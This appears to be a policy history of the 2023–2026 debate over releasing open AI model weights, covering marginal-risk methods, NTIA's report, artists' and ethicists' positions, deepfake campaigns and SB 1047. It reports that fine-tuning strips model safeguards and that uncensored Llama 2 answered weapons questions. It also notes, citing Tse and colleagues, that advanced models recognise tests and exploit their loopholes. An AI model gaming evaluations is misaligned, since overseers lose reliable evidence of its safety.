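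Openness advocates also argue that closed models concentrate power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say and do, which Kapoor and colleagues compare to the power social media companies have over public life. Anyone who downloads an open model can set different rules. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce the economic power of the few companies that supply chips and computing, and they estimate that training the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million in rented computing time. People who build on Llama can use it more independently of Meta, but they still depend on Meta or another rich company to train the next model.

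### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues traced some of the disagreement about misuse to studies that had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed a common six-step method for judging marginal risk, meaning the risk a released model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as web search. Voice-cloning fraud, in which a criminal imitates someone the victim trusts, illustrates what each step involves.

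1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst says who would do it and how. Here a fraudster, perhaps with no technical skill, copies a person's voice from a recording and phones a relative to ask for money.
2. *Measure the existing risk.* Criminals impersonated relatives on the phone before AI, and closed services can clone voices too. The analyst needs to know how often such fraud already succeeds.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* A voice-cloning company can vet its customers, a bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a family member can hang up and call back.
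4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* The analyst compares fraud using a downloadable model with fraud using the alternatives. If a closed service checks that the speaker has agreed and keeps records, a downloadable model removes a real obstacle. If its checks are easy to fool, the difference is small.
5. *Ask how easily new defences could absorb the increase.* Banks might add a further check for payments requested by phone, for example.
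6. *State the assumptions.* The result may change if cloning gets cheaper or needs a shorter recording.

In an invented example, voice-cloning frauds succeed 1,000 times a year with existing tools, and an open model would raise the number to 1,400. If new checks by banks stopped 250 of the extra frauds, the marginal risk would be 150 frauds a year. Real figures were scarce. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to a 2019 paper on voice cloning by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone. The paper described the threat and its own assumptions clearly, but only partly covered the four steps between these, and it made little direct comparison with closed models. Ovadya later co-wrote the paper by Seger's group. That paper's section on malware did worse, offering no evidence that open models had contributed to attacks.

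Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies and judged all but one incomplete. The complete study, by David Thiel and colleagues, traced most computer-generated child sexual abuse material to Stable Diffusion and models derived from it, and considered why existing defences would not work well against it.

The paper also assessed two cases. It rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low because ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found the weakness in the same piece of faulty code, free tools for such searches already existed, and defenders could use the models too. It found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop takes skill, but once one person has fine-tuned an image model to depict someone, many others can use it with no skill. Because some of these models run on a phone, the paper argued that it was too late to stop the underlying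 models from spreading. It supported action against the distribution of versions made to produce such images.

The method has gaps, some of which the authors acknowledge. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The authors set aside AI takeover as speculative, although loss of control is what many safety advocates fear most. The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Elmore wanted developers to show that a model is safe before release, whereas people who argue from marginal risk usually want critics to show how release makes things worse. Before a model is released, both sides may lack the evidence.

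The method also leaves out most of what creators object to, because it measures intentional misuse. A voice actor whose recordings went into a model without permission has a grievance even if nobody uses the model for fraud. Comparing an open model with a closed one trained on the same recordings would show little or no added harm from that training, even though the actor had lost control of the recordings.

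### The government asks about open weights

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the report. In February 2024 it asked the public about the risks and benefits of such models and what the government should do about them. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, while the Open Source Initiative gives the number as 362.

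Most of the comments that the Open Source Initiative chose to summarise favoured openness, which is unsurprising because the group advocates it. Meta argued that the wide use of American open models served the national interest. Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to closed models, praised the benefits of open ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned officials to distrust claims of danger made by AI companies that wanted protection from competition. Databricks, a data company, opposed restrictions on even the most capable open models. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, asked for risk categories and thresholds, but it too worried that overly strict rules would concentrate the market.

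Withers made the safety case to NTIA. He added that a Chinese laboratory could get around US restrictions on advanced chip sales, which were meant to slow China's AI development, by downloading a model it could not have trained itself. He also listed the benefits of open weights for research and for customers who want to run their own systems, and asked the government to test both sides' claims against evidence.

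Creators had little visible part in this debate. The 31 comments in the Open Source Initiative's selection include none from an organisation of artists, authors or performers, though the selection covers only about a tenth of the total and such groups may have filed others. The closest to a rightsholders' group is the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose roughly 375 members include academic publishers, according to its *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024). SIIA praised openness for giving more people access to models they could not afford to build. Stability AI told NTIA that image and audio models would help creators work faster and try new ideas.

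The US Copyright Office's own inquiry, which covered training data and fair use, gave creators a more obvious place to complain. Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) reports that the inquiry had drawn more than 9,000 comments by 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. The government was thus examining consent and the danger of open weights in separate offices.

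NTIA answered on 30 July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of them. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had argued for openness, called the recommendation "an important policy landmark". California's legislature was meanwhile considering SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models.

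NTIA used a stricter version of marginal risk than Kapoor and colleagues. It counted a danger only if it was greater with open weights than with closed weights or other technologies, including smaller AI models. For decisions about restricting weights, the danger also had to exceed that from models already released, since no rule could take those back.

Comparing a new open model with earlier releases makes sense for a single decision but can mislead over a series of them. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none may ever justify a restriction, even though the final model is far more dangerous than the first. NTIA saw a related risk that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction would appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability. It therefore proposed watching closed models for early warning signs, because open models tended to match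 them within months or years.

Stable Diffusion fell outside the inquiry's formal scope. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights). Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and no open image generator of the time had more than 10 billion. NTIA discussed such models anyway, and found that they had increased the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material and of fake sexual images of real people. It found the added risk unclear for biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. So its strongest evidence of harm came from models too small to be covered by any restriction it might have recommended. NTIA left copyright to the Copyright Office, and listed easier access to AI tools for artists among the benefits of open weights.

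### What stronger models changed

The objection that current models were not yet dangerous applied to the models of 2023 and has to be reassessed for each new generation. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological and similar weapons than the internet did. It expected this might change if models became much better at multi-step reasoning, and open-weight models have since done so. Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around a model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further.

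Withers suggested in 2024 that open models might fall further behind closed ones because of rising costs and growing secrecy. On at least one measure, OpenAI's test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, they had nearly caught up by the time the company released gpt-oss-120b. A small gap affects the calculation of marginal risk in two ways. Releasing an open model adds little raw ability to what paying customers already have, but the closed model's safeguards matter more, since they may be the main thing a misuser avoids by downloading the open one. Tse and colleagues reserve the heaviest testing, including outside audits, for open models that surpass the best closed ones. The 2026 dispute over Chinese models was partly about how close they had come to closed ones.

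Better models have also made safety harder to demonstrate. Tse and colleagues report that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This is a problem both for Elmore's proposal, which depends on convincing evidence before release, and for developers who want to show that a release adds no risk. Most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing tools, two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this. The framework's remedy is to decide in advance what would trigger a repeat of the comparison. New results couldn't undo a release, but they could inform the next one or warn defenders.

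Safeguards that still work after release would weaken the case for restriction more than any new test could. In 2024 NTIA said only that weakening a model's dangerous abilities before release "may work", and that nobody knew much about how different safeguards compared. By 2026 researchers had better evidence for one safeguard, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found this much more effective than defences added later. It addresses the weakness Withers described, because a model that never learned something has no hidden ability for fine-tuning to uncover.

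Filtering a model's training data protects better against amateurs than against states, because an attacker who has the removed material can still teach it to the model. Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that adding a dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter, because it takes a suitable dataset, skill and computing power. Withers worried about governments that secretly hold such data, for instance on how to break into computer systems.

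## 2023 to 2026: Ethicists, open-source groups and artists divide over openness

At the end of October 2023, a month after the protest outside Meta's office, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter defending open models, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Biden signed his executive order and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety that same week. Mozilla set out its own position in *A Third Way on AI* (2023), where it called that week an important moment in the AI debate.

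The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but said the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can protect society from large-scale harm. They also warned that rushed regulation might concentrate power and hurt competition. They argued that open models would help independent researchers study risks, regulators monitor large systems, and new companies enter the field.

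The statement makes a weak argument about releasing weights. Its signatories did not answer the point Holly Elmore had pressed a month earlier, that nobody can recall a model once it has been released. They also committed themselves to very little. They acknowledged "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", so someone who wanted developers to hold back the riskiest models could have signed.

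In all, 1,821 people signed. The first 82 names include several scholars known for their work on AI's present harms: Deborah Raji of UC Berkeley, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, and Abeba Birhane, then a Mozilla fellow. They signed alongside Meta's Yann LeCun, whom Elmore had criticised by name, three people from the French AI company Mistral, and a representative of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The list gives affiliations but not fields, so it doesn't show who counts as a safety researcher. The closest among the first 82 are probably Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, who argued for research access partly on safety grounds, and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier.

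Two people from LAION, which compiled the list of images used to train Stable Diffusion, also signed. The first 82 signatories include no artists' union or guild. The text doesn't mention copyright or consent, so an ethicist could sign it and still share Karla Ortiz's objections to scraping paintings.

The ethicists had practical reasons to want openness. In 2021 Birhane and two colleagues searched LAION-400M, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion's dataset, and found pornography, racist slurs and images of rape. They could search it because LAION had published it. But this is a better argument for open training data than for open weights, and the signatories did not distinguish between the two.

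Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models. Mozilla also opposed SB 1047 in August 2024.

### Does openness spread power?

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had already disputed the claim about concentrated power. Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal and co-founded AI Now, where West works with Kak.

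They accepted that an open model can offer real benefits because outsiders can examine, reuse and build on it. But outsiders mostly can't make a comparable one. That takes huge amounts of computing power, data, and the labour of people who label and check the data, and a few large companies control most of these resources. Such companies also created the standard software for building models, PyTorch (Meta) and TensorFlow (Google).

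A large company can also profit from giving a model away. Outside developers find its faults, write tools for it and get used to the company's methods, and the company can use their improvements in its own products without paying for them. Calling a model open also lets the company ask for lighter regulation in the name of small developers and science. Widder, West and Whittaker argued that publishing weights would not by itself reduce the industry's control over AI, and that people who wanted that outcome needed other measures as well. They did not conclude that companies should keep their weights private.

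This argument is more convincing about making models than about using them. An illustrator who runs Stable Diffusion at home doesn't need Stability AI's permission to make another picture, and the company can't raise the price. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who were much friendlier to openness, had similar doubts when it came to making models.

### David Evan Harris's case for restriction

David Evan Harris worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams from 2018 to 2023, and then taught at UC Berkeley. Although he had long taken part in the open-source movement, he concluded that open-weight models were too easy to misuse. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) calls them "unsecured", a term that reflects this view.

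One of Harris's students took 15 minutes to install Llama 2 Uncensored, a version of Meta's model without its safety features, on a laptop. It gave compelling, though not fully coherent, answers to questions about making bombs and killing large numbers of people. Harris also described GPT-4chan, an EleutherAI model that someone had trained to write hate speech. Users downloaded it more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face removed it, but other sites still offered it.

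Harris went looking for rules specific to open models and found that he needed hardly any. Almost every duty he could think of made sense for closed models too, but closed developers would find it much easier to comply. His main proposals were:

- a pause on new open releases until developers meet the other requirements and can stop people from removing safety features at much less cost than training a similar model;
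- registration and licensing of higher-risk models;
- legal liability for harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", with some liability for sites that host models;
- disclosure of training data.

Harris said developers should be free to release models once they could show that nobody could repurpose them for harm. No large general-purpose model is likely to meet that condition, because fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards and usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training. The pause would therefore probably have no end.

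His licensing rules would also have reached much further than Biden's order. He suggested several criteria, any one of which could put a model in the higher-risk class, including a training cost above $100,000 and the ability to make highly realistic images, audio or video. Image generators too small for NTIA's formal inquiry could therefore have needed a licence.

Harris thus offered creators more than most safety advocates did. Under his proposals, they would learn what a model had trained on, and someone harmed by a realistic fake might be able to sue the model's developer. But he did not propose that developers ask artists for permission. He wanted to ban only personal information, hateful content and anything related to biological or chemical weapons from training data.

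He took the worry about monopoly seriously, and suggested that governments build public computing infrastructure for training powerful models without private capital. This would address who pays for training, a problem Widder and his colleagues thought open weights did not solve. Developers would keep the weights of those models secure, so artists could not alter the models at home.

### Two ethicists before the Senate

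According to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, Harris repeated his case to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, saying that no AI law should exempt open-weight models. He also described attending meetings run by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with hundreds of people who were working to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. Harris had worked on bias, elections and harm to children, and was unsure what to think about extinction. Despite their different concerns, he found "almost no disagreement" on policy. He and the other attendees wanted liability, licensing, registration, and ways to trace AI-made content.

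Another witness, Margaret Mitchell, is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, though she spoke for herself. She co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models. She took a different view of release, describing a "gradient of openness" in which developers choose how much to release according to the risks they can foresee. For example, Hugging Face can require people to give personal details or prove they have completed a training course before they download a model.

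Such a gate controls the first download, but it can't stop the person who downloads the file from passing it on. Harris gave the senators an example. Researchers at Stanford had found child sexual abuse images in data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway eventually removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face, but Harris said many other copies remained there. Mitchell replied that she had not known this and wanted to follow it up.

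Mitchell worked for a company that promotes open models, but she supported creators' central demand for payment. She told Senator Amy Klobuchar that journalists should at least receive compensation when developers include their work in training data. She also recalled how easily the industry had gathered more and more data "while ignoring issues of consent, credit and compensation", almost the same words that Ortiz had used a year earlier.

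### The case against special treatment

David Atkinson, who teaches business law at the University of Texas at Austin, makes the broadest legal argument against favouring open developers. He used to be an in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes models along with their code and data. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that giving away the result doesn't make a developer's copyright infringement, privacy breaches or broken contracts acceptable.

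He accepts that open models are useful to researchers, but finds little evidence that open generative models do society more good than proprietary ones or weaken the dominant companies. He also thinks open developers harm their own cause by competing with commercial firms on performance, because they then face the same temptation to cut corners with data.

Atkinson proposes one narrow exception, a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability if they do genuine non-commercial research and strictly meet set conditions. It could protect a university team that trains a model on copyrighted paintings to study how models learn style.

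If the team releases the weights, a company can download them and build a product, leaving the artists no better off than if the company had scraped the paintings itself. A licence could forbid commercial use, but someone would have to detect breaches and enforce it. If the safe harbour covers the experiment but not the release, other researchers can't easily repeat the work, and Atkinson counts repeatability among the main benefits of open models. Supervised access for other researchers might be a workable compromise, though it would bring back the gatekeeper that EleutherAI and others object to.

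### Ethicists who sided with artists

Concern about research turning into commercial products was already prominent in *AI Art and Its Impact on Artists* (2023), by Harry Jiang and eight co-authors. The group included working artists and the ethicists Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru. Gebru had written the *Stochastic Parrots* paper with Mitchell and others. The group sided firmly with artists, arguing that image generators take work from them, imitate them without permission and make them reluctant to share what they create.

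*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) summarises two points about openness from the paper by Jiang's group. The first is "data laundering", in which academic or open-source projects gather material with public funds and private firms profit from the research. The second is that open-sourcing, a common answer to problems with software, is an incomplete answer to this one. Jiang's group suggested research funding from outside industry, education about technology and power, and rules requiring opt-in consent for training.

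None of these remedies would ban the release of weights. Gebru and her co-authors objected to how developers obtained the art and who profited from it, and on those grounds Midjourney is as much at fault as Stability AI. Their criticism of open-sourcing is easy to understand from an artist's perspective, because publishing a model lets others inspect it but also gives the artist's competitors a free copy. Safety advocates who want to keep weights private can cite this paper on the harm to artists, but it offers little support for restricting release.

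### Artists who use AI

Other artists thought campaigners had misrepresented them. On 7 September 2023 Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free licences, published an open letter from more than 70 artists who work with generative AI. The letter, *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023), had 191 signatures by the end of the month. According to Boucher, an artist who helped produce it, the campaign group Fight for the Future was also involved.

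The artists wrote that AI tools opened a career long limited to people with money, able bodies and the right connections. They denied that their work rested on "stealing" and said they had no interest in copying existing art. They also told Congress not to ignore fears about artists' livelihoods, and asked to take part in the discussions. Senator Chuck Schumer was about to host a forum on AI and had invited the Motion Picture Association and the Writers Guild, but no artist who specifically used generative AI.

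The letter does not mention open source or open weights, but one signatory, Tim Simpson, defended open tools in a comment that Creative Commons printed with its announcement, *An Open Letter from Artists Using Generative AI*. He argued that open-source tools keep the medium available to ordinary people "instead of being walled off into monopolized corporate silos", and that many proposed regulations put this at risk. Support for AI among artists did not necessarily mean a preference for open models. Elizabeth Ann West, a novelist who also signed, credited a closed OpenAI model with helping her publish three books in a year despite poor health.

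The signatories included company founders as well as independent artists. Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis co-founded Runway, which helped create Stable Diffusion and sells AI video tools.

Opponents soon replied with Thought for Your Penny's *An Open Letter Against Generative AI*, which accused the first group of favouring "exploitative generative AI" and invited artists, actors, ethicists and academics to demand a place in the same discussions.

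In October some of the Creative Commons group prepared a submission to the Copyright Office, *Artists Using Generative AI*. In it, Timm, Dadabots and colleagues argued that their tools depend on training with a broad range of material, including public web pages, and that an overly broad reading of copyright would make those tools worse. They wanted the law to deal with infringing pictures one at a time, as it does with photocopiers, while Ortiz wanted developers to ask artists' permission before training on their work. No rule on releasing weights could satisfy both sides, because they disagree about whether training requires permission.

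The digital rights group EFF points out that anyone can experiment with the free, open-source image generators, and warns that corporate control of AI would make creative work less varied. If every developer had to buy licences for millions of pictures, large companies could afford them more easily than volunteer projects could. That is a serious drawback of Ortiz's proposal, but artists have been asked to prevent it by contributing their work for nothing.

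### What 459 artists thought

Lovato and colleagues surveyed artists from March to September 2023, trying to reach a wider group than open letters do, since those attract people who already agree with them. They recruited the first 252 people through social media, flyers, artists' groups and personal contacts, and another 264 through a commercial survey panel. After they dropped incomplete responses, 459 artists remained.

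| View | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI art models are a threat to art workers | 61.87% |
| AI art models are a positive development for art | 44.88% |
| Developers should disclose in detail the art used for training | 80.17% |
| The artist whose style a picture imitates should own it | 41.39% |
| The person who used the model should own it | 39.22% |
| The model's creators should own it | 26.80% |

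About 22% of the artists considered AI both a threat and a positive development. People who had made art with AI were less likely to see it as a threat. The researchers describe the sample as similar to the American art workforce in gender, ethnicity and age, but it wasn't random, and anyone who identified as an artist could take part. Only nine people called themselves illustrators, too few to draw conclusions about that group. The survey also predates most of the lawsuits and several generations of image models.

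Lovato and colleagues report no question about open or downloadable models, and the closest one is about fair compensation for training. The most popular answer, chosen by 22.8%, was that the artist didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either. Another 17.63% would donate their work.

The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that about half the artists needed no payment but cared about who profited. Their 50.97% combines four answers, and two of these, donating the work and simply not needing to profit, express no concern about anyone else's profits. The other two, which object to others profiting, account for 133 of the 465 recorded choices, or 28.6%.

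Even so, some artists would apparently accept a non-commercial model but not the same model from a company. It is unknown whether they would still accept the non-commercial model if anyone could download it.

### Training only on openly licensed work

If the dispute is about permission, developers could train open models only on work that is free to use. In 2025, EleutherAI and academic partners tested this idea with the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma. These performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing.

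So a useful language model can be trained without unlicensed writing. The results don't show that the same approach would produce a model as good as the best of 2026, and they don't cover images. Artists who rely on broad training data, as Timm and colleagues do, could reasonably expect a narrower tool from this approach.

The approach fully meets the demand for disclosure, because anyone can examine the collection. It also helps small developers, who can download the text without paying for licences. They still have to pay for computing power, as Widder and his colleagues would point out.

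It meets the other demands less well. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study of Chinese painters, cites earlier interviews with 20 creative professionals, whose expectations were summed up as consent, credit and compensation. Open licences provide a kind of consent, but many authors chose them years before anyone trained a chatbot. Some works also carry a licence added by someone who didn't own the rights, and the Common Pile's creators acknowledge that they can't catch every case. Many open licences require credit, but a model's answer doesn't ordinarily name the writers it learned from, and none of them are paid.

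The Common Pile would only partly satisfy artists who object to corporate profit. It excludes work whose licence forbids commercial use, so an author can stay out by choosing such a licence. If an author chooses a fully open licence, large companies may use the work as freely as anyone else.

Consent to training also gives artists no control over how people later use the model. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, one participant said asking for consent would make generative AI "a lot more ethical", but she still worried that people would use the models to make sexual images or demean others. Once the weights are public, no company can block such images on every copy, and users can add an artist's style afterwards. Better licensing would not protect freelancers from clients who pay less because AI works faster, a pressure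 that *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* also describes.

Safety advocates would still want a separate check for hazardous material. The Common Pile includes openly licensed biomedical papers, patents and computer code, and a paper on making a virus more infectious could carry an open licence too.

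## 2024: Performers and safety groups ally on deepfakes and SB 1047

In February 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, published the open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. He and the other signatories asked governments for new laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video). Tong reported for Reuters that over 400 people from academia, entertainment, politics and other fields had signed. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) put the number above 850.

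Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed the open letter. VKTR's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* also names the film-maker Chris Weitz and Stuart Russell. David Evan Harris later described Russell's meetings on extinction risk to the Senate. Joy Buolamwini signed too, although four months earlier she had signed Mozilla's statement in defence of open models. Her reason, quoted in Verdict, was that people need "biometric rights" now that anyone's likeness is so easy to take and alter.

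### Safeguards that are "too easily circumvented"

Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* lists the letter's three demands. The first would make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even when the children are fictional. The second would set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly makes harmful deepfakes or helps spread them. Both would punish people for what they do with a model, so even a firm defender of open models like Ryan Khurana could accept them.

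The third demand was that developers and distributors prevent their audio and visual products from creating harmful deepfakes, and be liable if their preventive measures were "too easily circumvented". None of the three demands mentions open weights, but this one would be much harder for developers of open-weight models to meet, because users can switch off a downloaded model's filters and fine-tune away its refusals.

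How the law would treat such a developer depends on what "too easily" means, and the signatories did not define it. If a court considered how much effort an ordinary user needs to get around the safeguards, almost every open image model would fail. If it considered whether the developer had done what was technically possible, a company that left sexual images and famous people out of its training data might pass, even though users could still add a face with an adapter. The signatories thought that well-designed laws would not have to be very burdensome, which is plausible for closed services but holds for open developers only under the second test.

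By including distributors, the signatories also brought in the sites that host models and adapters.

### ControlAI and the performers' union

The campaign group ControlAI, whose main concern is that humanity could lose control to superintelligent AI, had made similar demands three weeks earlier. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) proposed that developers show that they had made their models unable to produce sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users could not easily bypass this restriction, and that the training data contained no illegal material. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as Holly Elmore had proposed for dangerous models in general. On its policy page, ControlAI proposed extending liability to companies that rent out computing power. ControlAI would have exempted satire and licensed uses of an actor's image.

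ControlAI compared its approach to the way society fights malware and child abuse material, where the law applies to suppliers as well as users. The comparison works less well for general-purpose image models, because malware has few innocent uses, while a model that makes fake videos of actors can also make storyboards.

SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and other performers, supported the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute, the safety nonprofit behind a 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, says it launched the campaign in February 2024. Its *Combatting Deepfakes* lists the union as a supporter, along with ControlAI, the Artist Rights Alliance, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and the youth group Encode Justice. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* says that ControlAI "spearheaded" the coalition and that most of its members came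 from "outside the AI risk sphere". It also says 64 British legislators endorsed a ban.

The institute regarded the developers of models that enable deepfakes as the core of the problem, and the campaign wanted bans at every stage of production and distribution. Supporting the campaign was therefore probably the closest SAG-AFTRA came that year to backing a restriction on open weights, whether or not its leaders saw it that way. The union's members stood to gain protection against imitation, but the campaign did not address their other complaint, the use of their work for training without consent. ControlAI required only that training data exclude illegal material such as child abuse images, so a developer could still train a voice model on an actor's recordings without asking.

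### What SB 1047 required

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was aimed at much larger models. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million to train, far below this limit. Stable Diffusion, the main target of complaints about deepfakes, was also far below it.

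The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", a category limited to events far more serious than a faked video of an actor. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included deaths or damage on that scale caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

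The definition included its own version of marginal risk by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other models covered by the bill did not count as sources, however. Under this exception, a developer could defend a release by showing that a library book contained the same information, but not by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same answer. NTIA, by contrast, had wanted to compare open models with closed ones and with models already released.

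Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. The attorney general could sue, and if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the limit, the fine could reach about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat, and the court could also award damages.

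Some of these duties ended when the copies left the developer's control, and others did not.

| Duty | Copies the developer controls | Copies other people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut them down | Yes | No |
| Protect them against theft and misuse | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Apparently not |
| Test, before release, what users' changes could make the model do | Yes | Yes |
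| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | Yes |

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the bill did not require developers who had published a model's weights to be able to shut down other people's copies. The bill still required them to consider, before release, what people might do with those copies. The required tests had to account for later changes, including the removal of safeguards, so showing that the model refused dangerous requests was not enough.

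Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. A company that spent $15 million and met the calculation threshold would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties above. A hobbyist who spent $500 on removing the model's refusals would have had no duties, but the original developer would have had to anticipate that kind of modification.

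SB 1047's definition of a "covered model derivative" was poorly drafted. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out a hobbyist's version. This was probably a mistake, since the bill's summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. The rule on testing for later changes would have applied either way.

### Why open-source groups objected

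On 8 August, before the final amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but thought it needed significant changes. They liked its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which resembled Harris's proposal from a year earlier. They objected mainly to holding developers responsible for what users do with their models. They argued that the developer of an open model cannot promise that nobody will misuse it, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. They also found the required standard, "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, too vague.

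The comparison with a word processor fits a model of ordinary ability better than one that could give its user instructions for carrying out the kidnapping. The complaint about vagueness was more persuasive, and the final bill used "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases.

Mozilla still opposed the bill when it reached Governor Gavin Newsom, arguing that it would make AI "less safe — not more" by helping a few large companies dominate the field. Mozilla objected in particular that a new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing limits with no legal requirement to update them as AI proved safe. This objection was at most half right, because the final text required a state agency to update the limits every year from 2027, subject to the board's approval, so that they applied to models posing a significant risk, but did not guarantee that the limits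 would rise. One of the board's nine seats was for a member of the open-source community.

Hugging Face's position was milder. Its researcher Yacine Jernite said that making developers more accountable was in line with what the company had asked for before (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Jernite worried about the bill's effect on models trained by public bodies, charities or groups of researchers, because such models help scientists and regulators understand the technology. Few of these groups could spend $100 million on one model, so the final bill would rarely have applied to them directly.

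The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta set up to promote open AI, supported a veto. It argued that the burdens on open-source development would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more reliant on proprietary ones. Its founding members and collaborators include Stability AI, Hugging Face and Sony Group, which owns a film studio and a record company. Sony's involvement suggests that not all rightsholders sided with the performers, although the alliance's statement doesn't show what each member thought.

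Democrats on the House Science Committee told Wiener that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, and cited NTIA's recent advice not to restrict open weights for now. Under the bill's final text, a shutdown could have cut off customers of a closed service, but not an entrepreneur who had downloaded a copy of the model.

Openness does not explain all of the opposition to the bill, because Google and OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, also wrote against it. After the bill received amendments that Anthropic had requested, the company, which also sells closed models, decided that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs.

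### Would the bill have phased out open models?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the strongest claim against SB 1047 in the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* (June copy in International Center for Law & Economics, 2024). The signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

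They were describing an earlier version of the bill. They read it as requiring developers to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse a model, and as threatening developers with criminal as well as civil liability. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an Assembly committee later proposed removing the "limited duty exemption", the clause behind the first complaint. The criminal penalties were also removed. In late August, a second coalition acknowledged in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) that the bill's supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but it still asked for a veto because the bill regulated how companies develop models.

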